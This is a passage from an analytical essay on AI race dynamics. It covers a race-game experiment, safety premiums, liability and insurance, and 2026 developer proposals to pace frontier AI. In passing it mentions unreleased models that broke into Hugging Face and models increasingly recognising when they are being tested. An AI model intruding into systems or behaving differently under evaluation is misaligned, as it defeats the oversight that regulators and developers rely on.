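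A player who won after choosing unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all its earnings, depending on the version of the game. The risk was proportionally lower for winners who chose unsafe development less often.

Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. Their opponent's last choice mattered more. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

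The rules of the game help to explain why even a 90% risk did not stop people. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe development have an expected payoff of 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, which raises their expected payoff to about 99 despite a 10% risk of losing everything. To remove that temptation, a safety premium would have to be worth about 40 and disappear after one unsafe choice. In a close race, a small cut in safety can be very profitable, which gives the opponent a reason to make one too.

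The players had no customers and could harm only themselves, so the experiment did not test reputation directly. Fernández Domingos and Han also found the effects of opponents and race position in exploratory analyses, after finding no effects in their planned comparisons. But if real developers behave similarly, a safety premium has to reach those that are behind, which often have the least reputation to protect.

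In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game and added races with three to five players. The seven models behaved very differently from one another, and a model's choices could change when the researchers presented the game differently. Adding players had no consistent effect. These results are therefore poor evidence for or against Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that more teams make a race more dangerous.

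### Harms that the premium does not reach

Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but they do not usually release untested drugs to do it. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. All three put less pressure on AI developers. In 2019 OpenAI, where Askell and colleagues then worked, wrote that many companies believed they could not make their products safe without the risk that others might beat them to market.

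Better information would help buyers protect themselves, but it would not make them pay to protect other people. In Tsoy's theory, for example, business customers pay for safety work only to the extent that accidents cost them money. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but considered developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. The companies best placed to prevent harm to others therefore suffer only a small part of it.

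*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much spending on AI safety would be justified. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. Avoiding that risk could justify spending 5% of national output every year if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones considers, at least 1% is justified, which would be roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. No hospital or bank would pay a share of that in the price of its software, because it would receive almost none of the benefit.

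Reputation also does little to prevent rare catastrophes, as the margin formula showed. Some dangerous models have no customers, like the unreleased ones that broke into Hugging Face. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months, perhaps to write code for the next one. Internal use is more valuable in a race because it helps the developer get ahead. A buyer could demand proof that a developer monitors its internal models, but it has little reason to pay for this unless it expects those models to harm it.

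Armed forces buy AI, but they may pay for less restraint, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. States also race for their own reasons. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts delay when an outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a contest in which each side fears that the other will move first. Neither side can expect the other to slow down for fear of losing customers.

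### Making developers pay for harm

Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a safety measure costing $500 million a year would remove that risk. The measure is worth its cost because it prevents $1 billion a year in expected damage. But if the developer has only $20 billion to lose, skipping the measure costs it an average of $200 million a year, which is less than the measure costs. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

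Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. If the developer also had to buy insurance for the next $40 billion of damage, a fair price would be $400 million a year. Skipping the measure would then cost it $600 million a year, so it would do better to adopt the measure and pay less for insurance.

Insurers can reward a safety measure with lower premiums only if they can tell whether it works. Otherwise they charge careful and careless developers the same. Insurance can even reduce safety, because an insured company has less of its own money at stake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives examples of insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or accepted paperwork in place of real precautions.

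Its author, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because market pressure is weakest there. Insurance policies typically exclude such risks, so Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement that the leading developers insure against them. Ideally, the developers would jointly own an insurer that covered only catastrophes. Sharing the losses would give each developer a reason to check on the others. The proposal would bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it alone owned.

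Neither liability nor insurance can cover every harm. If an attacker uses several AI models against a hospital, the hospital may be unable to prove which one caused the harm. Some damage, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, has no single culprit. A large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, or leave no court to hear the case. A government may also shield a military supplier from lawsuits.

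Binding rules can apply before anyone is hurt, and they can cover models that nobody buys. They also change the race, because they can make all developers careful at once. In the illustrative example, each developer expects 50 whether both are careful or both are fast, so a rule that makes both careful leaves neither worse off in the race, and no customer has to pay a premium. If a rule binds only one developer, that developer expects 10 less.

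Few such rules exist. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing severe risks, but most of these efforts were voluntary. Rules can also fail because regulators may know too little to judge a model, especially as models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict national rules could lead governments to compete for companies by loosening their rules.

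### Whether rules would cost a country its lead

Many opponents of regulation fear a rule that binds only one side. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (recounted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). An international agreement could bind both sides, but in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*).

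The argument for staying ahead is partly about safety. A country that finishes second has no say in how safe the winning system is, and a lead gives the country in front time to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two bitter rivals know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If paperwork cut that lead to 0.1 without making the system any safer, the chance would rise to 90%. On this view, a badly designed rule in the leading country makes people in every country less safe.

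Abiri calls the policy that follows from such fears the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a way to protect national security. The policy assumes that a lead will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It also assumes that regulation slows companies down, but 67% of participants in a US pilot of voluntary risk management said it had streamlined their work. Finally, it assumes that the country gains more from speed than it loses in safety, but Abiri replies that weaker oversight would let dangerous abilities, including help with propaganda and biological weapons, spread to everyone. If each country drops its safeguards to keep up with the others, all of them end up in more danger and none gains a lasting advantage.

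Abiri's evidence on the cost of regulation is weak. Abiri cites a voluntary pilot, but the companies that joined probably expected to benefit, and the pilot could not force them to delay a release. Abiri also cites an 80% rise in European AI investment, which does not show what investment would have been without regulation.

The argument about short leads is stronger. If being first is worth 20 instead of 100 because rivals soon catch up, the safety premium in the illustrative example needs to be only 2. But rivals that are close together also have more reason to cut corners, since a small gain in speed can change who is ahead.

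Some rules would both cut the risk and protect the lead. A requirement to guard a model's weights against theft makes it harder for criminals to get the model and for foreign competitors to copy it. The two goals conflict most when a rule delays a release or limits what a model can do.

### What developers asked for in 2026

Developers themselves asked for rules of this more costly kind in 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law for frontier developers that goes well beyond the voluntary White House Accord. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky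 training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested tying industry-wide limits to a shared measure of model capability (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

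These proposals suggest that developers do not expect reputation to pay for a slowdown. A company that thought customers would reward a 60-day wait could adopt one alone and advertise it. Amodei instead asked for a law that would also bind competitors, and warned that large technology companies should not regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In the illustrative example, a developer would also ask for such a law if its premium were below 10. Similarly, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies may support common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

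Critics see self-interest in Amodei's plan. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting him set the pace, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's position, and a reputation for responsibility might please investors.

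The details of the proposals offer a partial test of whether the companies are acting out of self-interest. Outside tests and evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its income, so they could hold back smaller competitors. A wait before using a new model would most disadvantage the company with the strongest one, which makes it an odd choice for a leader that only wanted to protect its position. A limit on ability would let followers catch up, which would suit OpenAI if Karpf is right that Anthropic was ahead. Each company may sincerely want a slower race and still prefer the rules that burden it least.

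The proposals also need more than the developers' support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's received a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so the White House could still resist a bill that Congress passed.

Even perplexity, the measure that OpenAI suggested, is in dispute. It shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Publishing such figures could also speed up the race if developers have not first agreed on limits, because the figures show how close the competitors are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model,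 teams take more risks when they know one another's abilities than when they know nothing.
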